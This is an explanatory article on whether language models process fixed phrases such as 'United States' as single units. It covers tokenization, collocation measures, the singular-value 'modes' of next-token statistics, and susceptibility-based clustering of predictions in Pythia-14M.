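# Do language models treat fixed phrases such as "United States" as single units?

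## Tokens, fixed phrases and what "processed as one unit" can mean

A language model is a computer system that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large ones. Some continuations are much easier to predict than others. In American English, the word after "United" is very often "States", and the word after "based" is usually "on". When the ending of a phrase is this predictable, a model might handle the whole phrase as one unit instead of working through it word by word. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggested that this happens in Pythia-14M, a very small research model with 14 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found groups of similar predictions that correspond to common phrases, and inferred that the model processes sequences like "United States" and "based on" "as atomic units". They made this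 suggestion in a single sentence in an appendix, and "atomic unit" could mean several quite different things.

In the most literal sense, almost every language model processes "United States" as two units. Models read and write tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define as words or parts of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached. Words in other languages are more often split into several tokens. For example, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens.

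A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token until the vocabulary is full. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard procedure first cuts the text at the spaces and allows no merge across a cut, so "United States" cannot become one token, however frequent it is. "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way" comes to 13 tokens for the same reason, although "by the way" and "Milky Way" each function as one word. If a model treats a fixed phrase (a token sequence that recurs in the same form, whatever its meaning) as one unit, it must do so in its internal processing.

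### How a model reads "the United States"

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 entries. To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. The probability of a phrase is therefore a product:

P(United States | the) = P(United | the) × P(States | the United)

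The last factor is forward predictability, the probability of the phrase's last token given the tokens before it. Even when this probability is 0.99, an ordinary model takes two steps to write the phrase's two words.

Nearly all current models are transformers, an architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) set out in an earlier draft of the same textbook. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design), and every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Two kinds of layer do most of the work. An attention layer brings in information from other positions. In simplified form, its output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors x at that position and all earlier ones,

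aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, for j ≤ i

with larger weights α where the vectors match better. A feedforward layer, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Attention is thus the only route between positions, and it runs one way, from earlier tokens to later ones.

In a text that opens with "the United States", the stream at "the" starts as the stored vector for that word. The layers have no other input, and the output spreads its probability over thousands of nouns and adjectives, including "United".

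At "United", the stream starts as the stored vector for "United". Attention can add relevant information from earlier in the text, such as the fact that "the" came before. The MLP layers can then shift the result towards likely continuations. Jurafsky and Martin describe the stream as representing the current token in the lower layers and usually the next token near the top, because the model is trained to predict the next token. So at this one position, a vector for "United" becomes a vector that favours "States" before "States" has appeared in the text.

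When the model processes "States", the stream at that position starts as the stored vector for "States", the same vector it would start with in "the Papal States". The stream contains nothing specific to America until an attention layer copies information from "United". Later layers can then combine the two, and the stream can come to represent the country. The model must also use this stream to predict the next token, which might be "of", a comma or "Senate". The vectors at "United" don't change, because later tokens can't affect earlier positions.

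### Predicting the ending and representing the whole

A claim that the model treats "United States" as one unit could be about the position of "United" or the position of "States". The prediction question, which arises at "United", is how "States" becomes likely as the next token and whether the model has a special way of predicting the last token of a fixed phrase. The representation question, which arises at "States", is whether the residual stream now carries one representation of the country instead of representations of two words.

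Predicting how a phrase ends is separate from recognising what the whole phrase names. A table of word-pair counts predicts "States" after "United" very well, but it contains no representation of the country. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that "Space" could begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station" just as well as "Space Needle", the tower in Seattle, so a model cannot add facts about Seattle until it has read "Needle". The model can still recognise the tower once the name is complete, even though the ending is hard to guess.

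"United" also has several possible continuations, though fewer. It can begin "United Airlines", "United Kingdom" or "United Nations", so what a model computes at "United" cannot be a settled representation of the country. Feucht and colleagues allow an exception for frequent names and helpful contexts. For example, after the pieces "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have identified the Eiffel Tower. By the same reasoning, part of the country's representation could form by the end of "the president of the United", because "States" is very likely to come next. A different next token could still overturn it.

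Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. *Models of Language and Multiword Expressions*, a 2022 review, holds that speakers build a vast proportion of their sentences from stored and relatively fixed sequences. Buckman and Neubig (2018), in *Neural Lattice Language Models*, argued for giving language models phrase-sized units, citing a reaction-time experiment by Siyanova-Chanturia and colleagues in which native speakers processed idioms faster than other phrases, even when the idioms were meant literally. They took this as evidence that phrases are entries in the mental lexicon. But Siyanova (2015), in *On the 'holistic' nature of formulaic language*, argues that faster processing does not show that a phrase is stored whole, because people may process a familiar phrase faster than a new one without holding it in memory as an unanalysed unit. Similarly, a model may give a phrase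 a high probability without treating it as a unit. The Pythia-14M clusters group predictions of a last token, so they are direct evidence only on the prediction question.

### Three strengths of "atomic unit"

In the weakest sense of "atomic", which concerns only prediction, some part of the network makes "States" likely after "United" and does little else. A high probability for "States" is not evidence of such a dedicated part, because general machinery for word pairs would also produce it. Models probably have such general machinery. *Bigram Subnetworks*, a 2025 conference paper, isolated small sets of parameters that are necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions. These sets can make up less than 0.2% of a model and lie mostly in its first MLP layer.

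To show that a phrase has a dedicated route, an experiment would have to disrupt the model's prediction of that phrase while leaving other predictions intact. Suppose an experimenter disables one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and the model stops predicting "States" after "United". If it still predicts "on" after "based" and "States" in "the Papal States", the route looks dedicated. If it fails on all sorts of word pairs, the head is part of a general mechanism. The model might also fail on highly predictable endings as a class but still complete looser pairs, which would show a special route for fixed phrases, though not a separate one for each.

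On a stronger reading, a model treats "United States" as one unit if the residual stream at "States" carries information about the country that the separate words do not supply. Finding information about both words there is not enough, because attention routinely copies material from earlier tokens. Jurafsky and Martin note that the vector at a position holds information about the current token and its neighbours in different subspaces (separate sets of directions), so the vector at "States" could hold information about both words without representing the phrase as a whole.

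Compositional meaning is usually defined as the whole being "a function of the parts", which *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up* (2022) contrasts with a top-down view. Every vector in a transformer meets this definition, because the model computes it from the tokens it has read. The useful test is therefore whether a simple rule that works for phrases in general also produces the vector for a particular phrase. The obvious candidate is adding or averaging the vectors of the parts, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) notes that this fails because it assigns the same vector to "black hole" and "hole black".

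Gong and colleagues also tested such a rule in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They split 500 words that are normally single tokens in two ("airport" into "air" and "port") and tried to identify each original word from among the 500. Averaging the two fragments' vectors identified the right word in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Vectors derived from the model's processing of a neutral sentence placed after the fragments did so in at least 98%. This shows that the models carry a representation of the whole word forward to later tokens, but not that the representation forms at the word's last token.

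Evidence that a model treats "United States" as a unit would be facts about the country that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors) can extract from the vector at "States" but that no general way of combining the two words could provide. The evidence would be stronger if copying that vector into another text made the model continue as if the text had named the country. Similarly, Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's representation with another's, and the models' answers shifted towards the replacement. Evidence against would be a sum of the two words' vectors that predicts everything the probe finds and has the same effect when copied.

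Taken literally, though, "atomic" means indivisible. On the most demanding reading, once the whole has formed, nobody can recover "United" from the stream at "States". Feucht and colleagues found something that looks like this at the last tokens of names and multi-token words, where their probes quickly stopped identifying the preceding tokens. If the parts stay readable at "States" as long as they do at ordinary tokens, this reading is wrong. A probe's failure wouldn't prove the parts are lost, because the information may only have changed form. Every stream also shifts towards predicting the next token in the upper layers, so fading that starts only there isn't specific to phrases. Even a complete loss at "States" would be local, because any later token can still attend directly to the vectors at "United".

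None of these readings implies another. A model could have a dedicated mechanism for predicting "States" after "United" and then represent the two words separately. It could represent the country while keeping both words recoverable. It could also lose information about the words without forming a combined representation, because later predictions make little use of that information.

### Predictable endings and meanings of their own

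Much of the confusion about fixed phrases comes from conflating a predictable ending with a meaning that does not follow from the parts. Linguists call phrases with such a meaning non-compositional. A phrase can have either property without the other, and the following four examples cover most cases.

"Based on" is predictable and has an ordinary meaning. Liu and colleagues observe that the words inside essentially fixed expressions, such as "by accident" and "in the long run", can vary very little, so models predict them with very little error. A model achieves that low error by learning that "on" tends to follow "based". This does not obviously require a separate representation of "based on" as a whole, any more than "based in" does.

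"Break a leg" is nearly the opposite case. Its ending is far from certain, since "break a" could also be followed by "record", "promise" or "window". But when said to an actor, the phrase means "good luck", which can't be worked out from "break" and "leg". A model needs something beyond the parts to interpret it, but only some of the time, because the phrase can also be literal, as when a skier breaks a leg. Buckman and Neubig make the same point about "rock and roll", which names a kind of music, while "sometimes, 'rock' is just a rock". A model that applied a stored unit whenever the words appeared would misinterpret the literal uses.

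Llama-2-7b, a model Meta released in 2023, splits the third example, "northeastern", into four tokens: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht and colleagues chose this word because none of the pieces means "north" or "east". Capitalization can also change the number of tokens, so "Hawaii" is two tokens and "hawaii" is four. When a word is split like this, a model almost has to build a meaning for the whole word. Researchers call this process detokenization, and *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) places it between layers 2 and 6 in two models. Models can do this for the pieces of a word, but that does not show that they do it for "based on", where each piece already has a usable meaning.

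Finally, "a new" is extremely common but has neither property, since thousands of words can follow "a" and a new car is a car that is new. Yet it appears alongside "United States" and "based on" in the table from which Gordon and colleagues drew their remark about atomic units. The caption describes the endings as highly deterministic, but the table gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which phrases have nearly certain endings and which are merely frequent.

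## Finding fixed phrases from how predictable their last token is

Word counts from ordinary text can show whether "a new" is a fixed phrase like "United States" and "based on", and they require no model. A bigram is two adjacent tokens, x and y. Let c(x) and c(y) be the number of times each appears in a corpus (a collection of text), c(xy) the number of times y comes directly after x, and N the total number of tokens. Every common measure of how strongly two tokens go together is calculated from these four numbers. The measures give different results, so whether a phrase counts as fixed can depend on which measure a researcher picks.

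### Five measures on five phrases

The counts below are for an imaginary corpus of 10 million words. The counts for "a", "in", "on" and "new" are close to what real web text would give. The rest, including all the pair counts, are invented. "United States" and "a new" have the same pair count on purpose.

| Phrase | c(x) | c(y) | c(xy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,000 | 2,500 | 2,100 |
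| based on | 2,500 | 37,000 | 1,500 |
| in order | 83,000 | 3,500 | 900 |
| a lot | 89,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| a new | 89,000 | 15,000 | 2,100 |

Forward predictability is c(xy)/c(x), the share of x's occurrences that are followed by y. Backward predictability is c(xy)/c(y), the share of y's occurrences that come right after x. For "United States", forward predictability is 2,100/3,000 = 0.70 and backward predictability is 2,100/2,500 = 0.84.

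Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the pair's count with the count that chance would give if the same words stood in random order:

PMI = log₂ [c(xy) × N / (c(x) × c(y))]

A PMI of 0 means that the pair is exactly as common as chance predicts, and each additional point means twice as common.

The log-odds measure, ln[c(xy)/(c(x) − c(xy))], compares how often x is followed by y with how often it is followed by something else. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, use this measure for phrases such as "pick up" and note that it is a transformation of forward predictability.

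Software that searches a corpus for phrases often uses the score (c(xy) − d)/(c(x) × c(y)), where d is a small constant. With d = 20, the five phrases get the following scores.

| Phrase | Forward | Backward | PMI | Log-odds | Phrase score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.84 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 277 |
| based on | 0.60 | 0.04 | 7.3 | 0.41 | 16 |
| in order | 0.01 | 0.26 | 5.0 | −4.51 | 3.0 |
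| a lot | 0.008 | 0.70 | 6.3 | −4.84 | 7.6 |
| a new | 0.02 | 0.14 | 4.0 | −3.72 | 1.6 |

Only "United States" and "based on" have predictable endings. In "a lot", the predictable word is the first one. A reader who sees "lot" can guess that "a" came before it, but "a" gives almost no reason to expect "lot" next. The same is true of "in order", though less strongly. "A new" is as frequent as "United States" in this corpus, but neither of its words is predictable from the other.

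Forward predictability is the relevant measure for the prediction question, because the model predicts y before reading it. Backward predictability is more relevant to the representation question. If "lot" nearly always follows "a", the stored vector for "lot" can carry most of the meaning of "a lot" by itself, leaving the model little to combine. Finding the phrase's meaning in the vector at "lot" would then be weak evidence that the model built a representation of the phrase.

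PMI is symmetrical, so it doesn't show this difference. It puts "based on" and "a lot" only one point apart, although only "based on" has a predictable ending. Its advantage is that it corrects for how common y is. Forward predictability ranks "a new" above "a lot" because "new" is a common word and so follows "a" fairly often anyway, while PMI ranks "a lot" higher.

Log-odds ranks phrases in the same order as forward predictability but spreads out values near 0 and 1, which makes it useful for comparing nearly fixed phrases. A rise in predictability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 because exceptions become ten times rarer. For a completely fixed phrase, the formula divides by zero, so the clearest cases have no score unless the researcher adjusts the counts.

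All of these figures also depend on how much text counts as x. "Lot" is unlikely after "a" alone but a good guess after "thanks a". A two-word window makes the regularity of "in order to" hard to see, because it cuts the phrase off before "to", the token that "in order" makes predictable.

### What real counts show

Public word counts confirm that three of the five phrases have unpredictable endings, even without counts for the pairs. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* announced counts from 1,024,908,267,229 words of public web pages. Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* provides shorter lists of the most frequent words and word pairs from that corpus, and *kaggle english word frequency*, a dataset on Hugging Face, has the single-word figures. "A" appears 9,081,174,698 times and "new" 1,551,258,643 times. Even if every "new" in the corpus came right after "a", the forward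 predictability of "a new" would be only 17%.

The same reasoning gives lower ceilings for the other two. "Lot" and "order" each appear fewer than 502,043,038 times, so "lot" follows "a" at most 5.5% of the time and "order" follows "in" at most 5.9% of the time. "Based" also appears fewer times than that, while "on" appears 3,750,423,199 times. "Based" therefore comes before at most 13% of the occurrences of "on", so the beginning of "based on" is unpredictable whatever the phrase's exact count.

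"Of the" is one of the most frequent word pairs in English, but "of" does not make "the" easy to predict. University of Pittsburgh's *Exercise 5*, a programming exercise for linguistics students, gives the pair's count in the web corpus as 2,766,332,391. "The" follows "of" 21% of the time, and "of" comes before 12% of the occurrences of "the". The PMI is 3.2, so the pair is about nine times as common as chance predicts.

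The programmer piskvorky posted a list of bigram counts on GitHub that seems to come from English Wikipedia, judging by entries such as "external links" and "may refer". In it, "United States" appears 1,201,240 times, "United Kingdom" 211,106 times and "United Nations" 81,394 times. From these three counts alone, "States" follows "United" at most about 80% of the time. The true figure must be lower, since "United" also precedes "Airlines" and comes at the end of football clubs' names. "States" is a very good guess after "United", but a model that treated it as certain would often be wrong.

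### Why rare pairs get high scores

PMI is known to overrate rare pairs. If two words always occur together and the pair appears c times, then c(x), c(y) and c(xy) all equal c, and the PMI simplifies to log₂(N/c). In the 10-million-word corpus, such a pair gets 11.3 if it appears 4,000 times and 23.3 if it appears once. Two misspelled words that each appear only once, side by side, would therefore outrank every phrase that appears more than once.

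The constant d in the phrase score is meant to prevent this. Bustos and Pertusa (2018), in *Learning Eligibility in Cancer Clinical Trials using Deep Neural Networks*, used the score to find medical phrases in 148 million words of trial criteria. They set d to 20, so a pair that appears fewer than 20 times gets a negative score, and kept pairs that scored above 500. The score as printed in the paper can never exceed 1, and the threshold makes sense only because Gensim, the software they used, also multiplies the score by the vocabulary size.

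Bustos and Pertusa's search found 875 bigrams, including "glioblastoma multiforme", "von willebrand" and "sunitinib malate". They wanted phrases that are "not compositions of the individual words", and replaced each bigram with a single entry before training word vectors. But the score measures only how exclusively two words occur together. Sunitinib malate is the malate salt of the drug sunitinib, so its meaning follows fairly well from its parts. The two words occur together because doctors rarely have another reason to write "malate".

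The constant d removes the rarest pairs, but the score still favors rare pairs among the rest. If two words never occur apart and the phrase occurs c times, the score is (c − d)/c², which peaks when c is twice d and then falls as the phrase becomes more common. In piskvorky's list, "Hong Kong" scores 124.9 and "United States" scores 9.5, although "United States" is nine times as frequent. Some of that gap is justified, because hardly any word except "Kong" follows "Hong", while "United" is also followed by words other than "States". "Based on" isn't in the list, probably because "on" is so common that no pair ending in it could score well.

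High counts can also reflect document layout. The most frequent bigram in the list is "external links", a standard heading on Wikipedia pages, and the third is "references external", which joins the end of one heading to the start of the next. "References external" is not a phrase, but a model trained on such pages would still learn to predict "external" after "references".

### Modes: patterns that phrases can share

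Each of these measures applies to one pair at a time, but a model has to predict all pairs with the same parameters, which can be easier when several pairs follow the same pattern. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) describes such patterns mathematically. The Pythia-14M study, which Murfet also worked on, takes its theory from this paper.

They start from a large table with one column for each context x and one row for each continuation y. Each entry q(y|x) is the probability that y follows x in real text, so every column adds up to 1. Contexts and continuations can each be several tokens long. When both are single tokens, the column for "United" would have a large entry in the row for "States", smaller ones for "Kingdom" and "Nations", and entries near zero everywhere else.

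A context that appears once in a billion words should not count as much as "the". Chen and Murfet therefore give each context a weight that depends on its probability q(x). The effect is the same as multiplying each column by the square root of q(x), which produces a matrix M with the entries

M(y, x) = √q(x) × q(y|x)

They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard method that writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern, or mode, has three parts: a list of weights on contexts (v), a list of weights on continuations (u), and a number s, the singular value, that gives its strength. Both lists have length 1, and the lists that belong to different modes are at right angles to each other. The three parts satisfy two equations:

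M v = s u and Mᵀ u = s v

In the first equation, multiplying the matrix M by the context pattern gives the continuation pattern, scaled by s. In the second, multiplying Mᵀ (M with its rows and columns swapped) by the continuation pattern gives the context pattern, also scaled by s. Adding all the modes together reproduces every probability in the original table. Each mode is a statistical pattern, but it can't always be read as a rule such as "after x, expect y", because its contribution to a probability can be negative.

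### When a phrase has a mode of its own

In one special case a mode is simply a phrase. Chen and Murfet define an absolute bigram as a pair xy in which nothing except y ever follows x and nothing except x ever precedes y. Forward and backward predictability are both 1. They prove that such a pair forms its own mode with singular value √q(x), and the proof is short:

1. Since y always follows x, q(y|x) is 1. The column for x has a single nonzero entry, √q(x), in the row for y. A list with weight 1 on x and 0 on every other context therefore gives √q(x) times the list with weight 1 on y.
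2. Since only x precedes y, the row for y has no other nonzero entry. Going backwards from y therefore gives √q(x) times the list with weight 1 on x.
3. These are the two equations that define a mode, with s = √q(x).

Both conditions are necessary. If x had other continuations, the first step would produce a mixture of them, and if y had other contexts, the second step would produce a mixture of those contexts. There is a small exception when two absolute bigrams have exactly the same probability, because the decomposition can then blend them into two equally valid mixed modes.

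A mode's strength therefore depends on frequency as well as certainty. An absolute bigram whose first token has a probability of 0.01 has a singular value of 0.1. One that is a hundred times rarer has a singular value of 0.01, although its ending is just as certain. The rarer pair has the higher PMI, 13.3 compared with 6.6. For absolute bigrams, PMI is always −2 log₂ s, where s is the singular value, so the strongest mode has the lowest PMI.

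The more relevant ranking depends on the purpose. A lexicographer looking for technical terms wants the rare, exclusive pairs. Someone asking what a small model has learned should care more about the frequent ones because, as Chen and Murfet point out, a network has a finite capacity to memorise absolute bigrams. Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, a common estimate of a trained model's complexity hardly changes when the weakest modes disappear from the data. A rare phrase could therefore be perfectly fixed in the text without visibly affecting the estimate. Chen and Murfet expect that researchers can bring rarer bigrams into the estimate by raising one of its settings, the inverse temperature.

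### "United States" and "based on" in a small example

Suppose "United" makes up 1% of all contexts and always precedes "States". "Based" makes up another 1% and "depends" makes up 4%, and both always precede "on". No other context leads to "States" or "on". These figures are far too high for English, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The relevant part of M is:

| | United | based | depends |
|---|---|---|---|
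| States | √0.01 = 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | √0.01 = 0.1 | √0.04 = 0.2 |

All other entries in these rows and columns are zero, so the rest of the language doesn't affect the result. "United States" is an absolute bigram and has its own mode with strength 0.1.

"Based" and "depends" share a mode because each word's column has only one nonzero entry, in the row for "on". The entry is 0.1 for "based" and 0.2 for "depends", so the mode's strength is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.05, or about 0.22. Its weights on the contexts are 0.1/0.22 = 0.45 for "based" and 0.2/0.22 = 0.89 for "depends", so the more frequent phrase has the larger weight. A second mode contrasting the two words would have strength zero, because both predict "on".

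In this example, "based on" is exactly as predictable and frequent as "United States", but it has no mode of its own because "depends on" has the same ending. To predict "on", a model doesn't need to distinguish the two phrases, since one pattern, "after these words, expect 'on'", covers both. A model may still distinguish them for other reasons, such as what comes after "on".

Real phrases rarely meet these conditions exactly, but changing the example slightly shows what happens when they come close. If "Papal" also always precedes "States" and has a probability of 0.0001, then "Papal States" joins the "United States" mode. The mode's strength rises only from 0.1 to 0.1005, and "United" still has a weight of 0.995. In practice the mode still represents "United States", and "Papal States" has no mode of its own, even though its ending is equally certain.

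Suppose instead that "United" leads to "States" 80% of the time and to "Kingdom" 20% of the time, and that nothing else leads to either word. There is still only one mode, with strength 0.1 × √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.082. Its continuation list has a weight of 0.97 on "States" and 0.24 on "Kingdom", so the pattern is now closer to "what follows 'United'" than to "United States". Two phrases with the same first word can therefore share a mode, as can two phrases with the same last word.

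The matrix M also separates "United States" from "a new", which have equal counts in the imaginary 10-million-word corpus. Each entry of M equals c(xy)/√(c(x) × N), which is 0.012 for "United States" and 0.002 for "a new". After "a", the probability of the next word is spread over thousands of other words, so "new" is a small part of whatever pattern describes the words that follow "a".

### An error in the formula for shared endings

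Chen and Murfet call the "based on" and "depends on" case a collective bigram. In a collective bigram, every context in a set S is always followed by y, and no context outside S ever is. The printed version of their lemma gives the mode's singular value as √q(y) × √|S|, where |S| is the number of contexts in S. For the example, this formula gives √0.05 × √2 = 0.32, but the matrix gives 0.22.

The matrix is right, but one step in the proof gives every context s the weight q(y), the probability of the shared ending. Under the paper's earlier definitions, each context should have its own weight, q(s). With the correct weights, the squared entries in the row for y add up to the total probability of the contexts, which equals q(y). The singular value is then √q(y), without the extra factor.

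A bound on the singular values of M supports the correction. Their squares add up to at most 1, because that total equals the average over contexts of Σ q(y|x)², which is never greater than 1. If 21 different contexts shared an ending with q(y) = 0.05, the printed formula would exceed this bound by giving a single mode a squared singular value of 1.05.

The other check makes the context x two tokens long. "The United" and "these United" then become separate contexts, so "United States" turns from an absolute bigram into a collective one. The phrase itself hasn't changed, and the corrected formula still gives it a strength of 0.1. The printed formula would give a strength that grows with the number of different words that can come before "United".

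The error doesn't affect the result for absolute bigrams, where |S| is 1 and the two formulas agree. But it would distort comparisons by making endings with many different contexts look much stronger than they are.

### Modes in real text

Chen and Murfet also calculated modes from the Pile, the large text collection used to train the Pythia models. For single-token contexts, the strongest mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" mainly to a comma. For two-token contexts, the seventh strongest mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the token "to". Another mode links "( ii" and "( v" to a closing bracket.

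The mode for "to" shows that "in order" is a context that makes the next token predictable. "In order to" shares this pattern with "in response to" and "were subjected to", much as "based on" shares a pattern with "depends on". Chen and Murfet observe that many of their modes have this form, with one dominant continuation and many contexts of equal weight. They call these modes perturbed collective bigrams and suspect that absolute ones are rare.

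These calculations are weak evidence about frequency, however, because they left out the weighting by q(x) that the theory requires. Without it, a set of n contexts that always lead to the same token gives a singular value of √n, no matter how often each context appears. The reported numbers fit this closely. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46.2, and every leading context has a weight of 0.0216. Both values point to a set of about 2,100 contexts. Some contexts in the other modes, such as "population is 383", must be very rare, and a context that appears only once in a sample always seems fully predictable because only one next token was observed.

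An unweighted calculation also ranks phrases with unique endings low. Any absolute bigram would get a singular value of exactly 1, whether it appeared twice or a million times, and would rank far below a comma that follows a thousand different words. "United States" may therefore have a mode of its own even though it isn't among the published examples. A weighted calculation on the same text could test this possibility directly for short contexts.

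Gordon and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the modes for the long contexts that language models read, because the full distribution q(y|x) is unknown. They instead treated the groups of predictions they found in Pythia-14M as indirect signs of the modes.

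## Clusters of similar predictions in a small language model

Gordon and colleagues looked for indirect signs of modes in Pythia-14M, in work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They made many small changes to the model's parameters, recorded which predictions got better or worse together, and grouped the predictions that responded alike. About 40 of the resulting 510 clusters correspond to phrases such as "United States". Those 40 clusters are the evidence for the suggestion that the model processes common phrases as single units.

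### How a component responds to a change in the data

The method uses susceptibility, a quantity that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*, a study of a model with 3 million parameters. Suppose "States" followed "United" slightly more often in the training data. Training would then favour slightly different parameters, and some parts of the model would change more than others. The susceptibility of a component, such as an attention head, measures how strongly and in which direction it responds to such a change.

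Retraining the model for every possible change would take far too much computation, but a short derivation makes it unnecessary. The loss on a single pair (x, y) is ℓ = −log p(y|x), which is 0 when the model gives y a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Training minimises L, the average of ℓ over the training text.

1. Imagine many versions of the model with parameters close to the trained ones, where versions with a lower loss are more probable. The probability of a version is proportional to exp(−nβL), multiplied by a factor that shrinks with distance from the trained parameters. The number nβ sets how much the loss matters.
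2. For a component C, let φ be the rise in L that results from changing C's parameters alone.
3. Giving the pair (x, y) an extra share h of the data changes the loss from L to L + h(ℓ − L).
4. This shifts the probabilities of the versions, and the average of φ shifts with them. For small h, the average changes at a rate of −nβ × Cov(φ, ℓ − L). Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

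Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance involves only the original data, so researchers can estimate the response to any change from one collection of nearby versions.

The following invented numbers show four equally probable versions of a model that differ only in one attention head.

| Version | Rise in overall loss | Loss on "States" after "United" | Loss on "Kingdom" after "United" |
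|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.85 |

The changes to the head that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting "States", so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, at about −0.0011. Baker and colleagues call a negative value expression and read it as a sign that the head helps to predict the token. For "Kingdom" the susceptibility is about +0.0008. They call a positive value suppression, although the head may just be raising the probability of a competing token, as it does here.

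Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities reflect how a model works. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had linked certain heads in the 3-million-parameter model to copying repeated text. The second-strongest pattern in the susceptibilities separated these heads from the others in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. But they also found that a token's susceptibility has very little correlation with how much worse the model predicts that token after a head is removed, so a strong response doesn't show that the model needs the head for that prediction.

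### Sampling nearby parameters

Gordon and colleagues collected nearby versions of Pythia-14M using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that resembles noisy training. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of text, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. They ran four chains of these steps and took 100 samples from each, with 55 steps between samples.

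Each prediction then gets a vector of 32 susceptibilities, one per component. The paper describes the components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24. The total would be 32 if the researchers also included the six MLP layers and the two tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Whether the MLP layers were included matters for phrases, because the parameters that *Bigram Subnetworks* found necessary for basic next-token predictions lie mostly in the first MLP layer.

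One weakness of the method is that nobody knows how near the "nearby" versions of the model are. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as their main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked this in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the parameters back hard enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only that pull and not the loss.

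Ji and colleagues tested estimates of model complexity, not susceptibilities, and their model is about 70 times larger than Pythia-14M, so their result doesn't refute the clusters. But if the samples from Pythia-14M move as far from the intact model, the clusters group predictions that fail in similar ways in a badly disturbed model. That would be weaker evidence about how the intact model computes them.

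### From 780,000 predictions to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 contexts, each paired with its next token, from each of 13 parts of the Pile, for a total of 780,000 pairs. The parts include web pages, Wikipedia, court opinions, patents, medical papers, computer code, emails from the energy company Enron and automatically generated mathematics problems. Because each part supplied the same number of pairs, the Enron emails and the mathematics problems have as much influence on the clusters as general web text.

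The researchers rescaled each component's values to the same mean and spread, then subtracted each vector's average. This removes a pattern that nearly all components share, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. Next they built a graph, a network that links each of the 780,000 pairs to the 45 with the most similar vectors. More similar pairs have stronger links.

A good cluster in such a graph has many links inside it and few leading out. Conductance measures this:

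conductance = strength of the links leaving the group ÷ strength of all its members' links

If the members' links add up to 1,000 and links worth 200 lead outside, the conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance close to 1, because almost all of its links lead outside. The search for groups with low conductance works as follows:

1. Pick a random pair that the search has not yet dealt with.
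2. Follow a random walk along the links that jumps back to the starting pair with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the pairs by how often the walk visits them. With the chosen settings, this ranks about 10,000 pairs.
3. Find the point in the ranking where cutting it off gives the top group the lowest conductance.
4. If that group contains more than 99% of the ranked pairs, there is no clear boundary, so set all the ranked pairs aside. If it contains fewer than 20, set only the starting pair aside. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster and remove its members from the search.
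5. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of all pairs remain.

The resulting clusters contain 976 pairs on average, and about 64% of the predictions belong to a cluster. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote a description of each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the descriptions. They also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters. In seven of these clusters, more than 90% of the sampled members fitted a single theme.

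Many clusters reflect what a token does, not just which token it is. The asterisk falls into different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics, and opening and closing quotation marks are mostly separate too. The letters "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" share a cluster when they are variable names after a multiplication sign. The phrase clusters are therefore part of a wider result about how Pythia-14M groups its predictions, and doubts about them don't apply to the other clusters.

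### Why a shared pattern should produce a cluster

The link between clusters and modes is an equation that expresses each prediction's susceptibility vector as a sum of responses to modes:

χ(x, y) = Σ a_αβ(x, y) χ_αβ − χ̄

In the sum, α selects a list of context weights from one mode, and β selects a list of continuation weights from the same mode or a different one. The coefficient a_αβ depends only on the text. It is the weight of x in context list α, divided by √q(x), times the weight of y in continuation list β. The vector χ_αβ is the model's response to that combination, and the constant χ̄ makes the average zero.

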